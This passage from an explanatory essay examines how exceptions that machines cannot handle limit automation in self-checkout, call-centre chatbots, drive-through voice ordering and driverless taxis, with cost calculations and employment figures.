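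Nobody knows how much of this loss is theft. The retailers in Hopkins's study put the share at between 6% and 80%, and the average guess in Beck's staff survey was 51%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of the loss. He may be right, but the estimates vary too widely to confirm it.

Having an employee check every basket would cost more than the missed scans do. If a check takes 90 seconds and the employee earns €14 an hour, each check costs 35 cents. Missed scans cost the store an average of between 2.5 and 12 cents per basket, so even at the higher figure, the checks would cost nearly three times what they saved.

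Rescanning only a few items in a basket takes less staff time than rescanning them all, but it misses many errors. ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) examined systems in which customers carry a handheld scanner around the shop and an employee sometimes rescans a few of their items. These partial checks found an error in 2.88% of baskets. When one retailer had its staff rescan every item in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets, they found an error in 43.4%. Some of those errors were in the shop's favour, because customers sometimes scan an item twice.

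Having customers do the checking is cheaper than having staff do it. When a screen asks customers to check or rescan an item, they correct the mistake in more than 80% of cases, according to the University of Leicester. Yet technology for detecting missed scans reduced losses by only 9%. One likely reason is that the 80% covers only the mistakes the system detects. Another is that most of these systems aren't built to catch walkaways (customers who leave without paying), according to Convenience Store. Screens that show customers a video of themselves reduced losses by 12%, and one retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates.

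Shops that use a scale in the bagging area face a choice between false alarms and unnoticed errors, as the bank did with its cheque-reading software. Staff complain about the scale's alerts, and some retailers have switched it off to avoid annoying customers. But at one grocer in the 2018 study, shops with scales on their self-checkout machines lost 52% more stock than shops without self-checkout, while shops with self-checkout but no scales lost 147% more. The last group had only 32 shops, which may have differed in other ways, so the exact gap isn't reliable.

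### Do the savings cover the losses?

For most supermarkets, the labor savings from self-checkout probably exceed the added losses. An industry report covered by Retail Customer Experience in 2026 estimated that self-service frees about four employees per shop, worth roughly $184,000 a year. Suppose a shop sells $30 million of goods a year and used to lose 0.67% of that, the average for grocers according to ECR Retail Loss. A 22% rise in losses would cost it about $44,000 a year. If it used to lose 1.5%, a higher estimate that Beck mentions, the rise would cost $99,000.

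Neither figure includes the price of the machines, and the savings estimate comes from an industry that sells them. The result also depends heavily on the shop. This one would be worse off if self-checkout raised its losses by more than about 0.6% of sales, which could happen where theft is common or nobody watches the machines.

That helps explain why some chains have cut back on self-checkout even as it has spread overall. Target, Walmart, Safeway and Dollar General have all reduced it in some shops. Moradi and colleagues report that retailers often gave losses and theft as the reason, while Eom and Schneider say retailers mainly cited customer satisfaction. These reasons are hard to separate because anti-theft measures are a large part of what annoys customers.

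Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, decided in 2023 to remove self-checkout machines from all but two of its 28 shops (Fortune, 2023). The two that kept them were among its busiest. Booths markets itself on personal service, so its customers are partly paying for a cashier who chats to them.

Most retailers have instead expanded self-checkout. Tesco, for example, has extended its use of handheld scanners that customers carry around the shop. Hopkins's study also found that retailers' total losses were no higher in 2026 than in 2018, although more of their sales now go through self-checkout. Retailers seem to have become better at controlling losses, partly by using staff. Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) lists active supervision among the study's most promising remedies, along with gates and cameras.

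### Laws that require an attendant

In 2024 California's legislature considered a Retail Theft Prevention and Safe Staffing Act, which would have regulated staffing wherever a shop used self-checkout. The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024) describes how Eom and Schneider's findings on understaffing became part of the debate. The bill did not become law.

Long Beach, California, passed its own rule in 2025, requiring large food shops and pharmacies to have at least one employee with no other duties for every three self-checkout machines in use. Few shops in Beck's survey would have met this standard. Of the staff who worked alone, 72% had five or more machines to look after.

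A rule like this makes waits shorter and theft harder, but it removes much of the reason for having the machines. A shop that needs one attendant for every three machines, instead of one for every eight, pays more than two and a half times as much for staff per machine. Several supermarkets in Long Beach responded by closing their self-checkouts. The closures may have suited the unions that supported the rule, since customers then needed cashiers.

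### What happened to the cashiers?

The United States has about 7 million cashiers and retail sales workers, according to Moradi and colleagues. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of cashiers would fall by about 10% between 2024 and 2034, partly because of self-checkout and partly because of online shopping. Many jobs would be lost, but the decline is slow for an occupation that Frey and Osborne gave a 97% probability of automation.

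The decline is slower than it would be if each attendant with six machines replaced six cashiers, because a shop doesn't keep six tills staffed all day and still needs cashiers for full trolleys. Many retailers have also moved people to other work, such as stocking shelves or packing online orders. At a health-food shop in Moradi and colleagues' study, managers cut the budget for checkout staff without cutting anybody's hours, because the shop had never managed to hire enough people to use the full budget.

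Jobs lost to self-checkout are easy to miss. The study included only cashiers who had kept working after their shops installed the machines, so it left out anyone who lost a job when the machines arrived. Cashiers also leave often, so shops can reduce staff by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. When one of three employees at a small shop on a military base retired, the store manager asked for a replacement. The shop got a self-checkout machine instead, which the general manager jokingly called the "third employee."

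## Do call centres, drive-throughs and driverless taxis show the same pattern?

The three services partly show the same pattern. In each, machines handle some cases and people handle the rest, as at Cabot Bank and the supermarket. But here the people can be thousands of miles away, because a chat, a spoken order or a taxi's camera images can reach them over the internet. The services also differ from one another in how long a case can wait. A customer in a chat may put up with a few minutes and a driver at a restaurant's speaker with a few seconds, but a taxi moving at 40 miles an hour can't wait at all.

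### Klarna hires people again

Machines in customer support mostly handle requests such as tracking an order, changing a booking, resetting a password or explaining a basic policy, according to Carey's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026). Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched one of the best-known examples in early 2024, an assistant that used OpenAI's technology.

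Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to Customer Experience Dive. That left more than a million chats for people. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that conversations took 2 minutes instead of 11, according to Fortune (2024). The comparison of times is probably unfair to the human agents, because the assistant presumably got the easier questions.

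The following year Klarna started recruiting people for customer service, and many headlines described this as a retreat from AI. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had concluded that customers often want to talk to a person, and said "there will always be a human if you want". The assistant also couldn't tell customers, when it launched, why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

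But according to OODAloop, Siemiatkowski said in 2025 that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, while the new recruits took "higher-end conversations" that Klarna had previously outsourced. Klarna was mostly changing who dealt with the exceptions, and one aim of the pilot was to replace the thousands of outsourced agents who had been dealing with them.

The effect on jobs is hard to measure for the same reason. Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company didn't replace people who left, according to Finextra. Those figures include engineers and marketers, and presumably leave out the outsourced agents, whose jobs were the most exposed.

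Klarna's "equivalent agents" are also a poor measure. In 2024, Klarna counted 2.3 million conversations as the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 each per month. In 2025, it counted 1.3 million errands as the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 each. Either the later cases were harder, or an "errand" isn't the same as a conversation, or Klarna changed the calculation.

### One bank, two results

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because it had introduced a voice bot for phone calls. It reversed the decision the next month and admitted an error, Information Age reports.

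Commonwealth Bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

Even the bank's own figure doesn't justify the cuts. In a 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so the 2,000 calls would have had to average about 51 minutes each to fill their time. At a more normal 10 minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The contact centre was taking about 50,000 calls a day, according to IT Brief Australia, so 2,000 a week was less than 1% of the total. An ordinary rise in demand could easily cancel out that reduction.

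It is unclear whether difficult calls contributed to the reversal. The bank told HRD only that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

By contrast, the same bank's chat service was settling almost nine in ten conversations without an agent by May 2026, Carey reports, and the bank had cut hundreds of contractors who answered chats from Johannesburg. A system that settles nine in ten chats leaves 70% fewer for people to handle than one that settles two thirds.

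The bank also added more than 140 jobs to its Australian contact centres over six months. The people who lost their jobs worked for another company on another continent, so counting only the bank's Australian staff would make it look as if AI had created jobs. In June 2026 the bank announced a A$140 million investment in human support, including extra branch staff. CX Today's *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* reports that the money is for moments such as buying a home or dealing with a scam, and that customers will be able to move from the app to a person without repeating themselves. This would reduce the same kind of handover time that made the insurer's remaining task more expensive than it looked.

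Microsoft's cuts also seem to have lasted. Its support workforce fell from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*. Judson Althoff, who runs its sales and service operations, said that AI was saving about $750 million a year in customer service and that more complex problems still needed people. Microsoft sells AI customer service tools, so it has a reason to advertise the savings, but a fall of 10,000 jobs is too large to be a pilot it could quietly reverse.

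Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, another company that sells support software, said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing part of the work. Hyatt Hotels cut 30% of its support staff in the Americas and also automated reservation changes, but the company told Carey's publication that the two were unrelated.

### When is a conversation settled?

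Firms usually report the share of conversations that ended without an agent. That share includes customers who gave up and customers who closed the chat and telephoned instead, so it doesn't show how many got what they needed.

Suppose a firm's chatbot takes 1,000 chats, and 900 end without an agent. If 100 of those 900 customers phone the next day and another 50 give up, the chatbot has resolved only 750 cases. The firm's exception rate looks like 10%, but staff deal with 200 cases, or 20%. The phone staff get busier, and nobody connects this with the chatbot.

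A vendor that charges by results has an interest in how a result is defined. Intercom, for instance, has charged firms for each conversation its Fin agent resolves, and has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. This rule is practical because few customers confirm that an answer worked, but it can't distinguish satisfied customers from those who lost patience.

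Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat contacts after it launched its assistant. This is stronger evidence that the assistant worked than the figure of two thirds, though some of the drop could come from customers who gave up.

Benchmarks can check whether the agent did the job. *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024, has a support agent talk to a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has to follow the firm's policy and change the right entries in a database. The benchmark compares the database with the correct result, so the agent fails if it books the wrong flight, even if the conversation was polite.

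It also repeats each task and measures how often the agent succeeds every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 60% of the shop's tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% on all eight of eight tries. Newer models do far better on single tries. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telephone-company tasks in the successor benchmark. If its errors were independent, it would still succeed eight times in a row only about 76% of the time (0.967^8).

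A simulated customer also has two accounts under different names only if the test's designers included that case. Such a benchmark measures consistency well on the cases its designers foresaw, but it is much less useful for estimating how often exceptions occur in a real call centre.

### Call-centre jobs are falling, but not everywhere

Call centre employment worldwide peaked in December 2023 and had fallen 5.3% by October 2026, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Revelio's quarterly figures go back to 2009. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarters, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

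In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move together with other office and administrative work. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. The timing and the comparison are consistent with AI chatbots holding down call-centre employment, since a general slump would have hurt other office work too. But the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes specific to call centres, such as customers doing more through apps.

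A fall of about 2% a year is also small compared with claims that machines settle two thirds or nine tenths of chats. Those claims come from individual firms and cover only chat, while many call centres mainly answer phones. The cases left to staff also take longer, as they did at Cabot Bank.

In the Philippines, however, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% that brought the total to 1.68 million. These are the industry's own figures, reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan.

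Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and it covers only 2025, while Revelio's figures run into 2026. Firms in rich countries may also be moving some calls to the Philippines while automating others. That would fit Revelio's finding that the decline began in high-income countries.

Fortune's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) cites a higher figure for the Philippines, 2 million call-centre workers, from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. That is more than the industry association's 1.9 million for the entire outsourcing sector, so it probably includes workers outside call centres. Slok takes the growth as a sign that AI hasn't displaced offshore workers. Punongbayan is more cautious and points out that hiring might have been faster without AI.

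AI can also help agents instead of replacing them. In a study of more than 5,000 support agents, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% or 15%, depending on the version of the paper, and the least experienced agents gained most. With a 15% gain, a firm would need about 13% fewer agents to solve the same number of problems (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87), if nothing else changed. To keep all its staff busy, it would have to attract 15% more work. The Philippine firms may be doing that by winning contracts from rivals abroad, which protects their own workers but not workers across the industry.

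At Cabot Bank, automation made exception-handling jobs better paid, but most call-centre workers who lose simple jobs don't get more demanding ones. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software and data, or customer success (helping business clients use a product), which raises median pay by 7% to 13%. Half of those who change jobs go to an office, a sales team or another customer service employer, and most of them take a pay cut.

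### The voice at the drive-through

Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a system called Presto Voice that was supposed to take drive-through orders. The company told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that this claim was false. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the first version of Presto's own technology. Software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system couldn't process any order without the worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but a person still entered about 70% of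 all orders.

Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. A restaurant employee might have stepped in on fewer than five of 100 orders while someone overseas entered all 100. In January 2023, one Presto executive worried that the company was boasting about its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

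A restaurant could still save money this way. If an order takes a minute, a restaurant employee earns $15 an hour and a remote worker earns $4, the labour cost per order falls from 25 cents to about 7 cents, even though a person still enters every order. As with self-checkout, apparent automation can shift the task to somebody cheaper.

Presto is therefore a weak example of exceptions slowing automation, because its machine couldn't handle the usual cases either. 70% of orders is too large a share to count as exceptions.

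Lefevre, Presto's later chief executive, thought the 70% figure made the software look worse than it was (Restaurant Business, *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*). Lefevre argued that remote workers stepped in too often, including on orders the AI could have finished. Presto began testing a version without those workers and warned restaurants that it would probably perform worse at first. By August 2024, Nasdaq had suspended trading in the company's shares.

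Drive-through workers make plenty of mistakes too. A study by the research firm Intouch Insight, reported by Entrepreneur, found that up to 14% of orders in 2023 were inaccurate. So a machine doesn't need to be perfect to be worth having. But customers may film a machine's mistake, whereas they tend to blame a person's mistake on that person.

McDonald's tested an IBM voice-ordering system at more than 100 American restaurants. Videos of its errors spread online, including one in which it added bacon to an ice cream. In June 2024 McDonald's decided to end the trial, though it said it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

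Taco Bell went further and had voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025. Its chief digital officer, Dane Mathews, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use it, because staff might cope better than the system at a busy restaurant with a long queue. One customer had reportedly ordered 18,000 cups of water to reach an employee. Wendy's was still expanding its own system at the time and planned to have it in at least 500 restaurants by the end of 2025.

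The layout explains Mathews's point about busy restaurants. Cars at a drive-through usually can't overtake, so one failed order delays everyone behind it. At a quiet time an employee can put on the headset and take over, but at lunchtime that employee is already packing someone's food. Even if exceptions are equally common at both times, each one causes much more delay at lunch.

There is little sign so far that these systems have removed many jobs. Presto promised that its system would free workers to prepare food, which is plausible because taking orders is usually only one of an employee's tasks during a shift. If the restaurant still needs that employee for the other tasks, the system saves time, but the restaurant pays the same wage.

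### What does a driverless taxi ask?

Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but they can request advice from remote staff. If a row of traffic cones makes it unclear which lane is open, for example, the car sends its camera images to an agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The agent doesn't steer. Waymo says the car stays in control throughout and can reject the suggestion.

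The car has to deal with anything urgent by itself. If a child runs into the road, there is no time to send a picture to an agent. Remote staff can therefore help only with exceptions where the car can safely slow down or stop while it waits.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, compared with one attendant for eight machines in the hypothetical shop. Even if every agent were always busy, the average car would get help only about 2.3% of the time. Waymo was then giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so agent time averaged less than two minutes per ride, including the time agents spent waiting.

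Other people clean and charge the taxis and fetch the ones that break down. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a car, because it can't close the door itself or drive with it open. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid DoorDash delivery couriers to close doors that passengers left open.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, needed more help. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, said the cars got remote help 2% to 4% of the time. These figures are compatible, because at 4% one agent could in theory help 25 cars, so most of the 1.5 workers per car must have been doing other work.

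The events that ended Cruise's driverless taxi service began with an error the car's system didn't detect, not with too many requests for remote help. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car's system then misinterpreted what had happened and, without requesting remote help, dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

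Waymo has had unnoticed errors too. In December 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them drove past stopped school buses.

Driverless taxis have had little visible effect on jobs so far. If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, the 51,000 daily rides that Waymo provided in California in September 2026 would equal the work of about 2,550 drivers. California has hundreds of thousands of ride-hailing drivers, many of them part-time, so a loss of that size would be hard to detect. Some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, so not every Waymo ride replaced one with a driver.

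### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had already designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it said they passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm its interpretation of the situation. Although this precaution was sensible when one light failed, so many cars sent requests at once during the power cut that agents were late to answer.

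Pooling agents works well only when exceptions happen independently, and a power cut causes many at once. If 300 cars needed help in the same minute and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need more than two minutes to handle them all. Meanwhile, the waiting cars would block junctions and create new problems for the cars behind them.

Average figures don't show this weakness. Taxis that need help 1% of the time are easy to staff for if their requests are spread over the year, but hard if the requests all come on one Saturday afternoon. Waymo could hire enough agents for the worst day, but they would have almost nothing to do on other days.

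Call centres have the same problem when a bank's app stops working or an airline cancels its flights. They can put callers on hold, while a taxi company has to find somewhere for the car to wait.

### Were exceptions really what slowed automation?

In some of these cases they were, but in others a different problem mattered more.

| Case | What seems to have limited automation most | Part played by exceptions |
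|---|---|---|
| Klarna's chats | Customers who wanted a person | Some, since the first assistant couldn't explain refusals |
| Commonwealth Bank's calls | A saving too small for the planned cuts | Unclear |
| Commonwealth Bank's and Microsoft's chats and support | Complex problems | Large, though thousands of jobs still went |
| Uber's support | A fragmented organisation | Small, by the company's account |
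| Presto | Software that couldn't take ordinary orders | Small |
| McDonald's and Taco Bell | Errors, and queues behind a failed order | Probably large |
| Waymo before 2020 | Rare, urgent situations | Very large |
| Waymo in 2026 | Permits, and the cost of cars and of opening in each new area | Small on most days, large in a power cut |

Uber is the clearest example of slow reorganisation. In July 2026 it cut nearly 10% of its customer service staff. According to an internal message quoted in IANS's *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (2026), a "fragmented" structure had made AI hard to use fully. The message isn't independent evidence, since a company cutting jobs has reasons to make the decision sound strategic. But the problem it describes resembles AT&T's experience with automatic switches, whose adoption also had to wait for the business around them to change.

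Connecting AI to old computer systems is another obstacle. Ashish Nagar, the head of Level AI, a company that sells customer-service software, told Carey, "It's the API, not the AI". An API is the connection through which one program gives instructions to another. A chatbot may correctly identify a refund request, but if it has no connection to the payment system, a person has to issue the refund. Nagar expects customer-service employment to fall by 10% to 30%, and he expects this to take five to ten years, partly because these connections are so slow to build.

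Rare situations slowed Waymo mainly before its service opened. Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix only in 2020. The cars could drive on an ordinary road on an ordinary day long before that. But the company couldn't remove the driver until the car was safe in situations that came up once in many thousands of miles, because nobody else could take over in time. A company can start using a chatbot much earlier, since the chatbot can pass an unusual question to a human agent and the customer only has to wait.

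Law and liability affect driverless taxis far more than customer service chatbots. In California, a company needs permits from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides, and Cruise lost its permits after one crash. A company doesn't need a permit to keep using a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong delivery date. Nagar thinks trust will matter more in healthcare, finance and insurance, where the stakes are higher.

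Cost seems to be the weakest obstacle to automating customer support, where saving money is usually the reason for doing it. Cost does limit driverless taxis, because each additional one is an expensive vehicle full of sensors, while a firm can run another thousand copies of a chatbot on rented computers.

These obstacles often appear in a firm's records as exceptions. A refund that the chatbot couldn't issue, a customer who refused to talk to a machine and a question that the model didn't understand are each recorded as a case that went to a person. Better AI would help only with the last. A firm with a 30% exception rate may buy a better model and find that the rate barely falls, because most of its exceptions were refunds.

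## How do exceptions become routine?

Once a firm connects its chatbot to the payment system, a person no longer has to handle refunds. Such changes are the best argument against the view that exceptions keep people in service jobs. Exceptions may delay automation for years, but a firm can change the work as well as the machine, and it has a reason to keep doing so as long as it pays people to handle exceptions.

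### Changing the setting to suit the machine

In 1960 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon described two ways to make a machine work well in a complicated, changing environment. Engineers can build a machine that adapts, or they can simplify the environment. Langlois (2002) quotes Simon in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* and gives the example of crossing North America. Explorers on foot could climb over or walk around obstacles. A steam locomotive can't, so the railway companies laid tracks.

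American banks did something similar for cheques in the late 1950s, when they agreed to print the bank's number and the customer's account number along the bottom in magnetic ink. Each character gives a distinct magnetic signal, so a machine can read it even if somebody has written or stamped over it. But the bank can't print the amount, because the customer decides it later, so Cabot Bank still needed people to read bad handwriting 40 years on.

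Barcodes, which American supermarkets began scanning in 1974, do the same for groceries. To recognise a tin of beans by its appearance, a machine would have to cope with dents, new labels and other tins that look almost the same. With a barcode, it only has to read a number. Printing the code costs the manufacturer very little, but the system was hard to start, because barcodes are useless without scanners and a scanner is hardly worth buying until most goods have barcodes.

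Autor's main example is a warehouse. Taking thousands of different products off shelves requires eyesight and dexterity that the robots of 2014 didn't have. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, automated the walking instead. Its robots slide under racks of shelves and carry them across a level floor to a worker, who no longer has to search the building. A laser pointer shows the worker which item to take, and the worker still picks it up, packs it and labels it by hand.

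The handling has been harder to remove. More than ten years later, Kowalski (2025) studied people who work alongside robots in online retailers' warehouses. The subtitle of the paper, *Unfulfilled*, refers to "the persistence of tough jobs".

Langlois doubts that firms can ever eliminate all variation, and a fast, inflexible system is more vulnerable to what remains. A walker can step over a fallen tree, but the same tree stops a train and every train behind it. Factories with assembly lines therefore employ maintenance workers, inspectors and managers to deal with surprises before they reach the line, or to restart it afterwards.

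### Offering a narrower service

A shop can also keep awkward cases away from the machine. If each item has an independent 1% chance of needing an employee, a customer with 10 items has about a 10% chance of needing help, and a customer with 40 items has about a 33% chance. A ten-item limit at the self-checkout keeps out the customers most likely to need help, without any improvement to the machine. A machine that takes only cards can't jam on a crumpled banknote or run out of change.

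Refusing cash lowers the self-checkout machines' exception rate, but it may not reduce the shop's work. Suppose 100 customers an hour use self-checkout and 20 of them pay cash. Ten of the cash customers and eight of the others need help, so the exception rate is 18%. If the machines stop taking cash, the rate among the remaining 80 customers falls to 10%. But the 20 cash customers now need a cashier for the whole sale, which probably takes more staff time than helping ten of them with a stuck note.

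The shop gains more if customers change their habits. Someone who switches to a card because the cash queue is too long no longer causes that kind of exception anywhere in the shop. Customers without a card can't switch, and some places protect them. New Jersey, for example, requires most shops to accept cash, so those shops have to keep at least one till for it.

### Who decides that a customer is old enough?

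Some exceptions exist only because of a rule, and changing the rule can remove them. Age checks, the most frequent problem in Beck's survey of self-checkout staff, are the main example.

In 2022 the Co-op, a British supermarket chain, tested self-checkouts that estimated customers' ages from photographs of their faces. The test covered four shops, mostly in areas with many students. According to ECR Group's *Age Verification at Self Checkout*, over 60% of the customers asked agreed to be photographed, and the system judged over 50% of shoppers to be older than 25.

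It isn't clear whether the 50% refers to everyone who received the prompt or only to those who agreed, so the share of age checks that no longer needed an employee could be about 50% or about 30% (0.6 × 0.5). Either figure might be higher in an ordinary shop, because many students are under 25. The system also needed good cameras, and the shops had to position the machines so that sunlight wouldn't cause errors.

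Fewer age checks would save time and could also reduce abuse and violence against staff. ECR Group reports that in some shops up to 75% of these incidents are linked to age checks.

Yoti, which sells this kind of software, reports from its own test that the software would classify 0.2% of 15- to 17-year-olds as 25 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Alcohol sales policy catching up on age verification in the US, UK*. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, said far more teenagers than that manage to buy age-restricted products now. Cameras and lighting may be worse in a shop than in the test.

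England and Wales have since changed the law to allow digital identity rather than facial estimates. Proof of age used to need a hologram or an ultraviolet mark, which effectively ruled out anything on a phone. Since 15 September 2026, shops can accept digital proof from a registered provider, according to the law firm TLT's guide *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). The provider must confirm that the customer is old enough and that the proof belongs to the person presenting it.

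Shops there still can't legally use facial age estimates for alcohol sales, even in tests, according to *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) from OfDIA, the government's digital identity office. A shop therefore couldn't simply repeat the Co-op's trial. The government had already ruled out the estimates in December 2024, partly because it had no framework for certifying them. Biometric Update's *UK pubs to accept digital ID for age assurance by Christmas 2025* reports that Tombs called this a mistake. But in the *Alcohol licensing age verification consultation results*, 68% of respondents agreed that such technology should only assist a decision about age.

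Shops also still need an attendant under the new law. A shop must refuse to sell alcohol to anyone who is drunk, or to an adult who is buying it for a child, and a phone can't check for either. OfDIA therefore says shops must not leave self-checkouts completely unsupervised. A shop where most customers use digital proof would get fewer calls for staff, but would still have to pay somebody to stand near the machines.

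Shops will probably be slow to adopt digital proof of age. According to ACS's *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, a briefing from the trade body for British convenience shops, most retailers were not expected to have the technology when the rules changed. Some shops will also have to apply to change their licence, because it lists the only kinds of identification they can accept.

In the United States, the rules on alcohol sales vary by state. California passed a law in 2011 that bans alcohol sales at self-checkouts, so a customer buying wine needs a cashier however good the machine is. In Pennsylvania, a law on cocktail sales requires age-verification scans, Biometric Update reports. A legislature can therefore turn an exception into a routine check or require a person to handle it.

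### Learning from past exceptions

When a person handles an exception, they also produce an example that a machine can learn from. If a keyer types in the amount on a badly written cheque, the bank has an image of the handwriting paired with the correct reading. With enough of these pairs, the bank can train software to read similar handwriting. It had to pay the keyer anyway, so the training data costs it very little.

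This works best for exceptions that recur often. Suppose a chatbot hands over 1,000 cases a month. Half belong to ten common kinds, such as customers who have changed their name, with 50 cases of each. The other half belong to 500 rare kinds that each come up once a month. If the software needs 100 examples to learn a new kind of case, it will have enough for the common kinds in two months, and the number of exceptions will halve. Collecting enough examples of the rare kinds will take more than eight years, and by then the firm may have changed its products.

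Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow improvement of such systems a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He took a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, six years before the company opened its driverless service to the public. In five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

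This is one engineer's rule of thumb, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had achieved. If it is right, it partly supports the optimists, because each nine removes 90% of the remaining failures for the same amount of work. But each nine is worth less than the one before, as the table shows for an invented firm that handles a million cases a year and pays £5 for each exception.

| Improvement | Exceptions removed per year | Saving per year |
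|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 90,000 | £450,000 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 9,000 | £45,000 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 900 | £4,500 |

If each improvement costs £100,000, the first pays for itself in less than three months, the second in just over two years and the third in 22 years. The firm would probably stop at 99.9% and pay people to handle the last 1,000 exceptions. A driverless taxi company can't make the same choice, because its failures may kill somebody.

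Better general models could change this calculation. Patel suggested that general models already have much of the common sense that self-driving engineers had to build, so using them for a new kind of work might be more like taking a driverless car to a new city than starting again. Karpathy didn't fully agree, because the models still made many mistakes. But a firm that stopped at 99.9% can try each new model as it comes out, and may get part of the way to 99.99% without paying for most of the work.

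Karpathy also suspected that driverless taxi companies had merely moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Four months later, Waymo published figures showing one remote agent for about every 43 cars, which suggests that it had eliminated most of the driver's work.

### When customers stop coming to the counter

The most drastic way to deal with exceptions is to replace the whole process that produces them. Langlois describes how Alexander Lagerman's machines in nineteenth-century Swedish match factories combined many separate tasks, often in a very different sequence from the one workers had followed. A machine like that doesn't have to solve every problem that came up in the old process.

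Banks spent decades automating work at their counters one task at a time. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000. Over the same period, the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Bessen attributes this partly to banks opening more branches, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Each new branch cost less to run because cash machines let it operate with fewer tellers.

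Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column about Bessen's research, reports that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, these changes would have left urban banks with about 7% fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). New urban branches could therefore have offset most of the job losses from smaller branch staffs, but any overall growth in teller jobs must have come from elsewhere, such as branches outside cities.

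The growth continued for a few more years and then reversed. The 2007 and 2011 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The last two figures come from the bureau's *Tellers*, which uses a slightly different measure.

| Year | Bank tellers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 500,000 |
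| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2007 | 608,000 |
| 2011 | 544,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

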